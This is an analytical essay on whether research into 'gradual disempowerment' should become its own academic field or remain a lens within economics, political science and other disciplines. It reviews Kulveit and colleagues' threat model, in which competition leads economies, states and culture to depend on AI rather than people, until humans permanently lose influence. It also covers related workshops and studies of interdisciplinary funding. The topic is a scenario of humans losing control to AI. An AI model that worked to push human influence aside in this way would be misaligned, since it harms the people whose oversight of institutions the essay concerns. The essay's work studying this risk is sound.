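# Should the study of gradual disempowerment be its own field or a lens within existing disciplines?

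## What gradual disempowerment claims and which disciplines it touches

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work that people now do. No AI system has to seize power for this to happen. Firms, governments and audiences turn to AI because it does a job better or more cheaply, and the people who used to do the job lose some of their influence over the institutions that depended on them. The name comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released in January 2025. Although the subject is economies, states and culture, a shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July in the proceedings of a computer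 science conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

In AI research, alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all the work humans can do. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another loss from which humanity could never recover.

Gradual disempowerment counts as an existential risk only if the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: surviving humans have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, and they have no realistic way to regain it. People could meet both conditions while remaining numerous and well off. Unemployment, inequality and bad government do not meet that standard on their own, since societies have often recovered from them. Kulveit and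 colleagues think disempowered people might not stay well off, or even survive, because keeping humanity alive and flourishing takes a great deal of the world's resources, and people without influence might be unable to secure them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a related term, "passive loss of control", as a scenario in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance on it. Douglas and Duvenaud are among its authors. Over-reliance suggests that people trust AI too much, whereas the 2025 paper mainly emphasizes competition, which would push aside even those who do not trust AI at all.

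### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and governments today mostly produce outcomes that people want. They call such institutions "aligned", a word that usually describes AI systems. In their account, institutions stay aligned partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. A government or firm that ruins its people therefore also ruins itself. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

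Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, made the political half of this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three hundred years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were the most effective way to achieve growth. Kulveit made the argument more briefly in the CBS News article *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), saying that citizens pay taxes and fight in the army.

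If AI becomes the more competitive option in nearly every role, from factory work to decision-making to companionship, institutions no longer need people. "Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that societies have done terrible things to their members. But those societies still depended on human effort, which left people some influence and brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. AI could remove this limit on how badly societies can treat people.

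Another claim is that AI would make people better at following bad incentives that already exist. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and producers know what they are making, but a producer who switches to long educational programmes loses the audience. If every producer had an obedient AI, clickbait would still be rewarded and they would all get better at pursuing that reward.

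The clickbait case also explains why the authors do not expect alignment research, as usually understood, to be enough. Duvenaud argued that even if developers solve alignment and AI systems faithfully follow their operators, civilisation as a whole could still move towards outcomes that none of these people want. If that is right, a laboratory that perfects its own models has solved only part of the problem, and much of the rest falls within the social sciences.

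### Losses in the economy, the state and culture

In the economy, the mechanism is competition. CBS News illustrated it with an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose owner has known the workers' families for years. A rival buys robots, customers want the cheapest hammer, and the owner must either buy robots too or close. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that an OpenAI employee adapted from a Harvard lecture and published in a personal capacity, extends the point from workers to managers and owners, who have a strong incentive to give up control if human involvement only slows the company down. The essay leaves open what happens next and allows that people might benefit tremendously, so one can accept the economic mechanism without accepting that it leads to catastrophe.

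The standard objection from economics is comparative advantage. Even someone who is worse than a machine at everything can gain from trade by doing what they are least bad at, so there should always be some wage at which a person is worth hiring. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but replies that the costs of dealing with people could exceed the gain. He notes that nobody wants to hire twelve-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that the wage might eventually fall below the cost of keeping a person alive. Whether either of these would happen, and when, depends on wages, prices and the costs of supervision, all of which economists know how to study.

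A government whose economy and army run on AI has less reason to educate or consult its citizens. Duvenaud expects that governments that let people participate meaningfully would probably be at a disadvantage against those that don't. He also thinks the process is unlikely to stay slow, and that the most likely course is a weakening of ties between people and the state, followed by a coup or some other rapid seizure of power. The paper, though, was meant to show that the slow process could be enough to disempower people on its own.

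The cultural part of the argument is the least developed, and Duvenaud credits it to Kulveit. It draws on theories of cultural evolution, in which beliefs and customs spread and die out somewhat as genes do. A group with sufficiently harmful customs used to lose members or fall to its neighbours. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that in his telling rejected both violence and sex. Wealth and a single global culture have weakened that check. With AI, machines could also produce culture and pass it to one another, and their norms could develop mostly apart from human life and perhaps against it. People would also pick up more of their own beliefs from conversations with machines. Wiblin called this the most original of the three mechanisms and perhaps the hardest to understand.

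*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people may be unable to stop this process even if they notice it, because of cross-system reinforcement, in which losing influence in one system weakens people in another. Voters might try to use the state, or public sympathy for human workers, to protect their place in the economy. But the companies that profit from replacing workers could spend part of that profit on lobbying and persuasion, and the resulting policies would make them richer still. Duvenaud calls good advice from loyal AI systems the biggest reason for hope, but he doesn't think it would be enough. People can see a war coming and still fail to prevent it, and governments may not allow citizens to own an AI that would really help them organise against the government.

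### A worked example: taxing AI profits

Redistribution is the most familiar remedy for mass unemployment, and following it through the three systems shows how the argument crosses from one discipline to another. Suppose that AI does most of the work, wages have collapsed and output has risen. The state taxes the profits of AI companies and pays every citizen a universal basic income (UBI), a regular sum. Kulveit and colleagues do not label the steps by discipline, so the division that follows is this report's reconstruction.

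So far the questions belong to economics: how much the tax would raise, whether companies would move their profits abroad or pass the tax on in higher prices, and whether the payments could cover housing and food. An economist might answer all of these favourably and conclude that the problem is solved, since the economy produces enough for everyone and the tax shares it out.

However, the state's income now depends on AI companies instead of its citizens' work. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a state in that position will have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. The economic problem has become the political problem of what makes a government keep paying people it does not need. Political scientists already study a comparable case in states that live on oil revenue. Duvenaud adds that if UBI is the only income people have, the way to get ahead is to campaign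 for a larger share for one's own group, so many citizens would become something like full-time activists. Politics would be unstable, with much more at stake, and governments would have a motive to shut their citizens out.

The answer to the political question depends in turn on what people believe. A government that has no practical need of its citizens may still support them because voters, officials and judges think humans deserve it. That belief falls within the study of culture, and Duvenaud doubts it would last. He imagines people arguing that the resources that support one human could run perhaps millions of more sympathetic virtual beings, and dismissing anyone who claims a large fixed share for humans as "speciesist". The state might also use AI to shape what citizens read and hear, making it harder for them to organise to defend the payments.

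The example then returns to economics. If citizens lose the political fight, the payments shrink, and they have less money for the next political fight.

Two papers from 2026 on other subjects take up only part of this chain. *How to Count AIs*, a law paper on liability for AI agents, proposes a new kind of corporate entity for them and considers the objection that this would hasten disempowerment. It recommends redistribution to people who lose their jobs to automation. Against other kinds of disempowerment it relies on politics, since humans "will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." Pointing out that people will still have the vote does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that it will keep its influence once the state can do without the voters.

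Unlike the lawyers, who take the political system as given, *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the political step of the gradual disempowerment argument. It predicts that states living on taxes from AI will lose their incentive to look after citizens, and concludes that legislatures should pass such taxes early, while governments still care. This remedy is fiscal, and passing it early would not change the dependence on AI revenue that the paper identifies as the cause of the problem. It might even bring that dependence about sooner.

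### How far existing disciplines enter into the argument

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences examines the 2025 paper together with a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He welcomes the attention that both give to society, but finds that they use sociology, economics, political science and other disciplines "only superficially". His main complaint is that in these scenarios each loss makes the next one more likely, and nothing counteracts this. Historically, people have organised against technologies and institutions that threatened them, and he expects conflict over AI to slow, redirect or reverse the process.

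This is a serious objection to the claim that the loss would be permanent. It is less damaging to the account of incentives, which could be correct even if resistance often succeeded. "Gradual Disempowerment" considers resistance, and Duvenaud has said that AI would also help people to see what is happening and coordinate, and that it is "not at all clear" which force would win. But if that is unclear, the strength of the feedback is unknown. Cross-system reinforcement is currently a plausible mechanism supported by examples. To show that it outweighs the opposition it provokes, researchers would have to study both together.

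*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) calls for research on ways to protect human influence, on how much of it people have already lost, and on the behaviour of many interacting agents at the scale of a civilisation. It describes this work as highly interdisciplinary and names seven relevant fields, but does not say who should organise it.

Researchers could make gradual disempowerment its own field, with shared problems, its own journals or conferences, and members who judge one another's work. Or it could serve as a lens, a set of questions that economists, political scientists and others study with their own methods, submitting the results to their own referees. The tax example suggests that the choice depends on how strong the links between the steps are. Each step has a discipline that could study it, but no discipline is responsible for the links. Separate studies would capture most of what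 matters if the links are weak. But if they are as strong as "Gradual Disempowerment" argues, those studies could all be sound and still miss the danger, and someone would have to be responsible for studying the whole process.

Very little writing addresses this choice directly. The plainest statement in favour of a field comes from Duvenaud, who said after a workshop in July 2025 that people from different disciplines should come together and "begin building a new field of research" (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, 2025). The organisers' account, *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025), ends by asking readers for "advice on field-building". A podcast interview with Duvenaud from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, spends about nine minutes on "Building post-AGI studies", a name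 for research on society after AGI in general. On the other side, Jedlička wants a much larger role for the existing social sciences, but he criticises the content of the scenarios, and he could make that criticism equally well against a new field or inside one.

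## What makes a research area a field, and what a lens is instead

Duvenaud called for a new field of research, which is less than a new discipline. In *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities*, the sociologist Jacobs (2013) defines a discipline as a subject with university departments that teach undergraduates, train doctoral students, and hire new teachers from people who hold that doctorate. His definition depends on jobs and degrees, and very little on the content of the knowledge. For example, he considers all languages intellectually equal, but in American universities Spanish is a discipline and Swahili is not, because teachers of Swahili do not have doctorates in it and students rarely take degrees in it.

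A field can exist without the loop. Demographers, who study populations, have their own associations, journals, textbooks and methods. But very few American universities have a demography department, and most demographers look for jobs in sociology departments. Jacobs (2014) observes in *New book — In Defense of Disciplines, by Jerry A. Jacobs* that successful interdisciplinary areas soon acquire national meetings and peer-reviewed journals, but typically lack control over the hiring of university staff.

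A lens needs even less, since researchers keep their own discipline's methods and referees. Jacobs does not use the word "lens", but he gives the example of the economist Gary Becker, who claimed family life as an area of economic decision-making. Becker did not need a department of family economics to do this, or colleagues who called themselves anything other than economists.

In practice, a field differs from a lens in who reviews its papers and who hires its researchers. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, has studied how competition between states erodes the welfare of their citizens. He would be using gradual disempowerment as a lens if he submitted that work to a political science journal, and working in a field if he submitted the same paper to a journal whose referees all study gradual disempowerment.

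### Movements

New fields seldom form without a campaign. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross treat such campaigns as the academic counterpart of social movements. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme despite resistance from other scholars. Its core members know what the programme is and organise to advance it. The movement is temporary, and it is political because its members want to redistribute attention, posts and money. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Frickel told Luke Muehlhauser that ideas succeed when their champions build networks and alliances. He considers the belief, held by many scientists, that the best new ideas drive science to be largely mistaken.

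The sociologists Frickel and Gross propose four conditions that favour a movement. High-status scholars are dissatisfied with the prevailing way of thinking. Money and jobs are available. Members can spend time with possible recruits in places such as laboratories and conferences. They also connect their ideas to what other scholars already care about. Frickel and Gross drew these propositions from case studies and did not test them on a full survey of movements. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), an essay on the theory, objects that it lists favourable conditions without tracing how particular institutions and networks produced a particular change. The propositions are therefore better for describing a movement than for predicting whether it will succeed.

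Not every movement tries to create a field. Frickel and Gross also count campaigns to raise a neglected topic, bring new methods into an existing area, or redraw the boundaries between areas. An organised effort to get economists to study gradual disempowerment within economics would also be a movement if other economists resisted it. Holding workshops and recruiting people could lead to either a new field or a lens within existing disciplines.

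### Six tests

Neither Jacobs nor Frickel and Gross provide a checklist, but their accounts suggest several tests. If a movement has a programme that its members recognise, a field should have shared problems. Jacobs reports that builders of new fields hold conferences and found journals, so a field should have its own venues. It should also have its own referees, since he argues that disciplines supply the communities that evaluate and certify scholarship, and that interdisciplinary areas find this hard to reproduce. A field needs money and jobs, so it should have paid posts. It should also offer training, since new fields produce textbooks and curricula.

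The remaining test is recognition by outsiders. Jacobs (2017), in *The Role of Disciplines in Interdisciplinary Exchange*, points out that the leaders of a new field have to convince not only their academic rivals but also university deans, funding agencies, prospective students and the general public that the field is legitimate.

Some of these tests matter more than others. Shared problems, venues and referees make a group of researchers a field, while paid posts, training and recognition affect whether the field outlives its founders. A new journal alone would be weak evidence of a field, because new journals are common. Jacobs cites a database of about 28,000 active peer-reviewed journals and a growth rate of 3 per cent, which implies about 840 new journals a year. Referees are harder to find, because enough people have to know the subject well and be willing to reject one another's papers.

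### The workshops and their speakers

The closest thing to a venue for work on gradual disempowerment is a series of three workshops. Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit, who wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" with two others, organised the one held in Vancouver on 14 July 2025 (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). They wanted to know which arrangements that are good for people, if any, would be equilibria, meaning that they would tend to persist once in place.

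In their invitation, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they listed five questions:

- Would aligning single AI systems with single people be enough to solve problems of global coordination?
- Will agency tend to operate at ever larger scales, or at several at once?
- Are there several very different states in which a future civilisation could settle?
- Do Malthusian conditions, in which a population grows until its members can barely survive, make it hard to preserve values that bring no competitive advantage?
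- What evidence could tell us which way things are going?

This is a recognisable set of shared problems, and at least one of them has produced a real disagreement. MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition sometimes pushes states into treating their own citizens worse. Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, replied directly with a model from evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread according to how well they do against other strategies. In his model, competition between only two states can have a stable outcome in which citizens keep their welfare. The two speakers gave different answers to the same question, as one would hope to see in a field.

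The Schwartz Reisman Institute, which supported the workshop, lists 13 talks. It lists two speakers with a department of political science or law, MacInnes and Kirthana Singh Khurana, and none with a department of economics. Khurana, of the law faculty at the University of British Columbia, compared aligning corporations with aligning AI. Their two talks account for 21 of the 127 minutes of recordings, or about a sixth, which is nearly the same as their share of the number of talks. Two talks on broader themes, by Joe Carlsmith and Richard Ngo, take up 52 minutes in total. The count may miss a few social scientists, because the institute lists some speakers, such as Fazl Barez of Oxford, with a university but no department.

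The San Diego workshop took place on 3 December 2025, the first day of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) announced it in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* and said one goal was to "nurture the field of post-AGI research". They hoped to draw on machine learning, political science, mechanism design, macroeconomics, history and other subjects. By the rule used for Vancouver, none of the nine speakers on their draft programme has a department of political science, law or economics. A looser count gives one, because Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia is an economist, as the programme of another event, *Journalism Workshop*, confirms. Four of the nine worked for AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Midjourney and Zyphra).

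*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the invitation to the workshop in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026, lists ten speakers "so far" but gives no affiliations, so they cannot be counted by affiliation. The titles of their talks lean towards the social sciences. Samuel Hammond's subject was statecraft, Michael Muthukrishna's cultural evolution, and Sean Lavelle's military instability. Seb Krier's talk was on "Coasian" bargaining, named after the economist Ronald Coase, in which the parties to a conflict settle it by paying one another. But people trained in any subject can give a talk on statecraft, and a title does not show whether political scientists would accept the argument.

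These numbers are too small to establish a trend, particularly as the lists for San Diego and Berkeley were provisional. Still, the organisers named several social sciences among their sources and then drew most of their identifiable speakers from elsewhere. A field can start this way, but it is a weakness for this one because so much of the argument about wages, voters and states depends on what social scientists know.

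The same lists show that only one speaker came back. The three programmes have 32 places for speakers, filled by 31 different people. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust appears twice, in July on scenarios for AI's economic impact and in December on what a universal basic income would involve. Stephen Casper of MIT spoke in Vancouver and then helped to organise the San Diego workshop. Of the people who wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", only Turan and Krueger had not organised the Vancouver meeting, and each appears once as a speaker. The number of new speakers suggests that the organisers are good at recruiting, but researchers in a field normally return to answer their critics. Apart from the organisers, there is little sign of a settled membership, at least among the speakers.

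### Referees, posts and training

The workshops do not have referees in the usual sense. Their organisers invited people to apply to attend, and the announcements contain no call for papers. Choosing speakers involves judgement, but it does not require anyone to check a finished argument or send it back for correction. After the San Diego meeting, Duvenaud wrote that the organisers were posting videos and transcripts of the talks, which makes the work easy to find but does not mean it has been reviewed. "Gradual Disempowerment", the paper that gave the subject its name, was peer reviewed at ICML, where the referees come from the existing field of machine learning.

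The announcements don't mention a journal either. A chat group, such as one on Discord, could keep people in touch between workshops, but it would be a venue in the relevant sense only if its members used it to judge one another's research.

Some people are paid to do related work. Many of the speakers work at non-profits or AI companies, and Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* relays a report about one such job. The researcher would lead work on AGI's influence on economics, law, health and education, as well as on machine consciousness and the step from AGI to superintelligence. Gradual disempowerment could take up all of that person's time or none of it. The company also decides whether the job continues. In a discipline, specialists choose new specialists, and Jacobs argues that this partial protection gives them the long time horizons that speculative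 research needs. Research on gradual disempowerment is highly speculative and currently lacks that protection.

There is even less to report on training, since the workshop announcements offer no course, textbook or degree. Douglas has published a list of research projects and offered to comment on one-page plans from the first ten people to send him one. He expected that a motivated and smart undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. This may be the right way to begin, but his estimate suggests that newcomers don't yet have much to learn first, whereas ten hours would barely cover the reading in an established field.

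### What outsiders recognise

The idea of gradual disempowerment has reached people outside the group that studies it. ICML accepted the paper, CBS News explained it to a general audience, and Jedlička criticised it as a philosopher would criticise any serious claim. All three responded to a hypothesis, but none treated "post-AGI studies" as a field with experts to consult. A dean or funding agency would have to treat it that way before creating posts.

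Researchers also take related questions back to existing communities. Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute told the Vancouver workshop that alignment must include the institutions in which people develop and use AI. He made a similar case at the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, where he argued for building institutions for societies of people and AI systems. Korinek spoke about the economics of transformative AI at the San Diego workshop. Eight days later, Stanford University hosted an event on the same subject for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), where leading economists spoke alongside technologists, investors and policymakers. Neither the London nor the Stanford event needed a field of post-AGI studies. However, they are limited evidence for the lens, because a discussion of institutions or economic growth may never address whether people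 keep their influence.

The area therefore clearly passes only the test of shared problems. It has the beginnings of a venue and a few related jobs, but lacks its own referees and training. "Movement" describes it better than "field", because it has a programme, an organised core and a series of meetings at which to recruit. Of the elements of a movement, resistance fits least well. Duvenaud suspects that experts speculate too little about the world after AGI because speculation looks "relatively amateurish". That would be a reason for scholars to avoid the research programme, which is milder than opposing it.

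### Whether post-AGI studies is the same subject

All three workshops use the term "post-AGI", whose subject only partly overlaps with gradual disempowerment. The organisers of the San Diego meeting assumed that AI will eventually transform society and that people will be able to control or align it. Those assumptions set aside the danger of a hostile AI but not the danger that concerns Kulveit and colleagues. Three of the nine titles on the draft programme refer directly to human power, disempowerment or a slow loss of control.

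Other talks in the series are less closely connected to gradual disempowerment. Jacob Steinhardt proposed filling the internet with examples of AI systems acting on good values, so that later models would learn from them. Casper discussed the spread of powerful models that anyone can download. One theme of the Berkeley programme was how AI systems will think about themselves, and it included a talk by Krueger on how a pause in AGI development would work. Some research on gradual disempowerment also doesn't concern a world after AGI. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much influence people have already lost, which can be studied today. A healthy field of post-AGI studies might therefore neglect gradual disempowerment, and economists or political scientists might study it well without adopting the "post-AGI" label.

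A workshop in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026 is a harder case, because it shares the label but has different organisers. It was part of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large machine learning conference. P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026) is about which research will still be relevant once AGI is widely available. Its listed topics are how discovery changes when machines generate knowledge, how human insight can keep pace with automated research, how to oversee autonomous science, and what will count as a scientific contribution. The talks included Sohl-Dickstein's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (2026) and Yang's *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2026), which had a wider social subject.

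The Rio workshop, ICLR's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026), had a call for papers and a list of accepted ones, which the other series did not. The two also share some people. Of the 13 groups of authors on the Rio programme, one includes Barez, who had spoken in Vancouver, and another includes Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, who was on the San Diego programme. But the Rio organisers asked what will become of scientists and their work, and someone could answer all their questions without considering whether citizens will keep any control over the state. The workshop should therefore not count as a venue for gradual disempowerment research, though an individual paper there might contribute to the subject.

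The same reasoning applies to Foresight Institute's *After AGI* (2026), a satellite event of ICML 2026 in Seoul about speeding up the benefits of powerful AI and mapping good futures. It belongs to the Existential Hope programme, which Beatrice Erkers had represented in Vancouver. A good future in which people keep their influence would interest both groups. Yet the event starts from the benefits that the heads of AI companies have promised, such as the end of all disease, and a population could receive those benefits while losing its say in how society is run. Counting every event with "AGI" and "after" or "post" in its title would make the field look much larger and more settled than it is.

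### Douglas's new subfield

Douglas has suggested that one part of the problem might call for "a new subfield" extending game theory. Game theorists study situations where the result of each player's choice depends on what the others choose. They usually start with a fixed list of players and what each one wants. Douglas would like a theory that works at every scale, in which players can combine into larger players and split up again. A trade union shows the difficulty, because it bargains with an employer as one player with one demand, but its members disagree, vote and sometimes leave.

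This matters for gradual disempowerment because citizens shape the state, and the state also shapes what its citizens want, through schools, laws and the news. A plan to make the state obey its citizens' wishes leaves mostly open where those wishes should come from. Douglas hopes for a formal account of arrangements that handle this well, such as one that would explain why the United States Constitution does not lead to a centralisation of power.

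So far Douglas has only a proposal for a theory, with none of the social parts of a field. He compares the solution he hopes for with information theory and game theory, which he thinks turned out to be natural and elegant, and he would not be surprised if most of the pieces already existed. Successful theories spread beyond the people who devised them. Patell used evolutionary game theory to answer a political scientist, and Jacobs notes that demographers, cancer researchers and engineers all use the same statistical methods for analysing the time until an event happens. If Douglas's theory worked, economists and political scientists could adopt it, which would make gradual disempowerment easier to pursue as a lens.

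The mathematics could also be too unfamiliar for the referees of any discipline. The people who understood it would then have to judge one another's papers, which would give them a reason to form a community.

It is unclear which of these Douglas means by "subfield", since a subfield normally has a parent discipline. When Jacobs checked in 2013, the American Economic Association did not list behavioural economics among its 20 major domains or 134 specialty areas, but only in a longer list of 891 sub-specialties, even though Daniel Kahneman had won a Nobel prize for work in the area. An economist in such a small specialty still relies on the discipline for posts and recognition, so a subfield of economics would be much closer to a lens than to a separate field. Douglas does not name a parent discipline. He also thinks the full theory may have to wait until aligned AI systems can work it out,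 in which case there might never be many human specialists to organise.

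## The case for a separate field

Duvenaud has called for a new field, but neither he nor anyone else has published a full argument for one. Such an argument has to combine remarks by him, Douglas and Kulveit with research on how funders and journals treat unusual work, and fill in the steps they leave out. It has four premises:

- The central claim of gradual disempowerment concerns interactions between the economy, the state and culture, and no discipline rewards its members for testing these.
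- Disciplines hold fixed the things that are in dispute.
- Peer review and funding penalise research that crosses disciplines or starts from unfamiliar assumptions.
- Without dedicated posts, researchers go back to topics that earn them jobs.

Even if all four are true, the conclusion also requires that a new field would do better.

### Interactions between systems

A disagreement about culture illustrates the first premise. Tom Davidson responded to "Gradual Disempowerment" by arguing that people could keep their influence over culture as its customers, since even if AI systems come to make better books and films than people do, those works will have to please people as long as people are still the big spenders. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that culture made for humans might well survive as a niche, but he expects that niche to be very small beside the culture that machines produce for one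 another, and easily overrun. Someone who studied only culture could not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about how much of the world's wealth people will hold, which is an economic question, and partly about whether the law will keep protecting that wealth, which is a political one.

Measurement faces the same difficulty, because the meaning of an economic measure can depend on a political and cultural dispute. Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is working with Kulveit and others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions on which experts and forecasters could bet. An obvious candidate is the share of national income that goes to humans. But Duvenaud expects that hybrids of humans and AI will one day claim to count as human. If they succeed, the measured share could stay high while most of the income goes to machines.

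Douglas would like someone to study how gradual disempowerment, hostile AI, coups and other dangers would interact if they all developed at once. For example, he guesses that putting AI development into a single nationalised laboratory would reduce the pressure to race, and so lower the risk of misaligned AI, but might also make a coup more likely and leave citizens weaker against the state. Specialists in any one of these dangers would judge the laboratory on only part of the evidence.

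These examples show that the questions cross disciplines, but not that disciplines refuse to reward people who pursue them. There is good reason to doubt such a refusal. Political scientists and economists have long studied how wealth affects power, and Duvenaud relies on cases of the kind they study. He contrasts Saudi Arabia, where oil pays for the state and the princes' many cousins hold comfortable jobs with little political freedom, with Norway, where a strong democratic government committed itself to sharing the oil money. He also cites Dafoe's account of Prussia, which began to educate its population in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed educated soldiers. MacInnes was still a political science student when he presented his related work in Vancouver.

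A defender of the premise could reply that such studies examine one change at a time. Oil freed some governments from needing taxpayers, but it did not also replace the journalists, teachers and friends from whom citizens learn what a government owes them. AI might do both. Comparing Norway and Saudi Arabia can therefore suggest what happens when a state stops depending on its citizens' work, but not what happens when the same cause also changes their political beliefs.

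The reply is sound on the research itself but barely covers how researchers are rewarded. Economists could build a numerical model of the linked systems with existing methods, and no one calling for a separate field has shown that economics journals would reject it. The first premise is therefore half established. The hypothesis does span several disciplines, but whether testing it would hurt researchers' careers depends on how referees and employers behave.

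### What the disciplines hold fixed

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that economists' models go no further than machines as very good complements to human labour, making human work more valuable instead of replacing it. In his view, economists seem unable to imagine anything beyond that. He knows that some take full automation seriously, but he thinks most do not and are failing to do their job.

Kulveit broadened the complaint in his February 2026 essay *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. He thinks economists let the numbers in their models change after AGI but assume the structure of the economy stays much the same. He grants that this mostly worked for earlier technologies. Technologists predicted that society would be transformed once everyone had free access to most human knowledge, or could contact almost anyone instantly, and economists were right to be less excited. But he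 thinks AGI will be an exception, and that most economic models of the world after it are irrelevant or misleading.

Douglas is more concerned with property rights, which he expects will not protect people by default. Some people dismiss gradual disempowerment because they expect these rights to hold, keeping humans who own AI rich and influential. Douglas objects that many existing models take these rights as given, and he would like researchers to treat property and other foundations of society as things that can change.

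An example with invented numbers shows what a model can miss if it assumes that property rights are fixed. Suppose that people own the whole economy at the start and that it grows by 10 per cent a year. Each year they also lose 2 per cent of their remaining share through taxes, bad bargains and changes in the law. After 50 years the economy is about 117 times as large, and people own about 36 per cent of it. They are about 43 times as rich as before, but someone or something else owns the rest. A model with fixed property rights sets the 2 per cent to zero. It would correctly predict that people get richer, but it would rule out their loss of influence by assumption.

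Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy as an example of owners who fell behind even though nobody seized their property. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned the land, had the political connections and could see what the new entrepreneurs were doing. They still missed most of the new wealth and, as far as he understands, ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. He does not claim that humans are bound to go the same way, and he admits that he has no decisive account of why they could not collect a small rent forever.

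The complaint about labour is already partly out of date as a description of economics. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which labour's share of income falls towards zero, and the workshop organisers themselves recommend *The economics of transformative AI*, a lecture by Korinek that allows for a sudden collapse in wages. The complaint about property is not out of date in the same way, because a model can let wages vanish and still assume that people own the machines. But it applies mainly to economic models, since historians and political scientists who study revolutions, confiscations and failed states have never been able to take property for granted.

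Another, more general problem with the premise is that every model holds something fixed, because nobody can learn much by changing everything at once. An economist may keep the law constant to find out what automation does to wages, then relax that assumption in the next paper. Researchers in a new field would also have to hold some things fixed. The San Diego organisers, for example, started from the assumption that AI would transform society, which many economists would want to argue about.

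Duvenaud and Kulveit could answer that an author who adopts an assumption for one paper can drop it later, but a profession that has used it for generations may reject papers that drop it. An economist who commented on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* reported something like this, saying that it is very hard to challenge the implicit assumptions and century-old traditions of macroeconomics. If that experience is typical, a few bold models will not be enough, because their authors will struggle to publish them. Otherwise, Douglas's criticism is a good reason to write better models, which economists can do without leaving economics.

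### Referees and funders

The same economist said that publishing academic papers on transformative AI "is a nightmare" because reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and editors prefer to play it safe. Papers that make small changes to the established literature are much easier to publish, but the economist thinks their results are probably irrelevant or misleading. The economist has tried to publish such work, but this is one person's account, and authors are not the best judges of why journals rejected their papers.

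Two large studies of other kinds of research give the premise broader support. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (2016), by Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua, examined all 18,476 proposals, including unsuccessful ones, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five consecutive years. The programme suited the study because its single annual competition covers basic research in every discipline, from the arts to the sciences.

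They measured how interdisciplinary each proposal was using a method that ecologists use for biodiversity. A proposal scored higher if it was more evenly divided between fields, and if those fields were further apart. A proposal that was half computer science and half political science would therefore score higher than one that was nearly all political science, or one that combined two neighbouring branches of it. They found that proposals with higher scores were less likely to be funded, even after allowing for the number of collaborators, the main field of research and the type of institution.

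In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied every research article from 2001 in the Web of Science, a large index of academic journals. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and scored it higher the less those journals had in common. Only about 11 per cent of the papers made any new combination. They classed the top 1 per cent in each subject as highly novel.

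Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the 1 per cent most cited in the long run, but less likely to be among the most cited over short periods. Their citation counts also varied more, and they tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor (fewer citations per article on average) than one would expect. A university that judged its staff on a few years of citations and the prestige of their journals would therefore undervalue some work that later proved important.

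Neither study can show that referees are biased, because both report correlations. Interdisciplinary proposals may fail more often because they are harder to write well, or because applicants know less about some of the fields involved. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua had no measure of a proposal's quality independent of the council's decision. Researchers could test for bias more directly, for example by sending referees the same proposal under different disciplinary labels.

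The citation study deals with this problem a little better. If novel papers were simply worse, they should not be cited so much in the long run. But the sample contains only papers that some journal accepted, so we cannot use it to estimate how many novel papers were never published. Researchers with novel papers may also have chosen less prestigious journals, perhaps because they expected rejection elsewhere. And citations show that other researchers used or discussed a paper, not that it was right.

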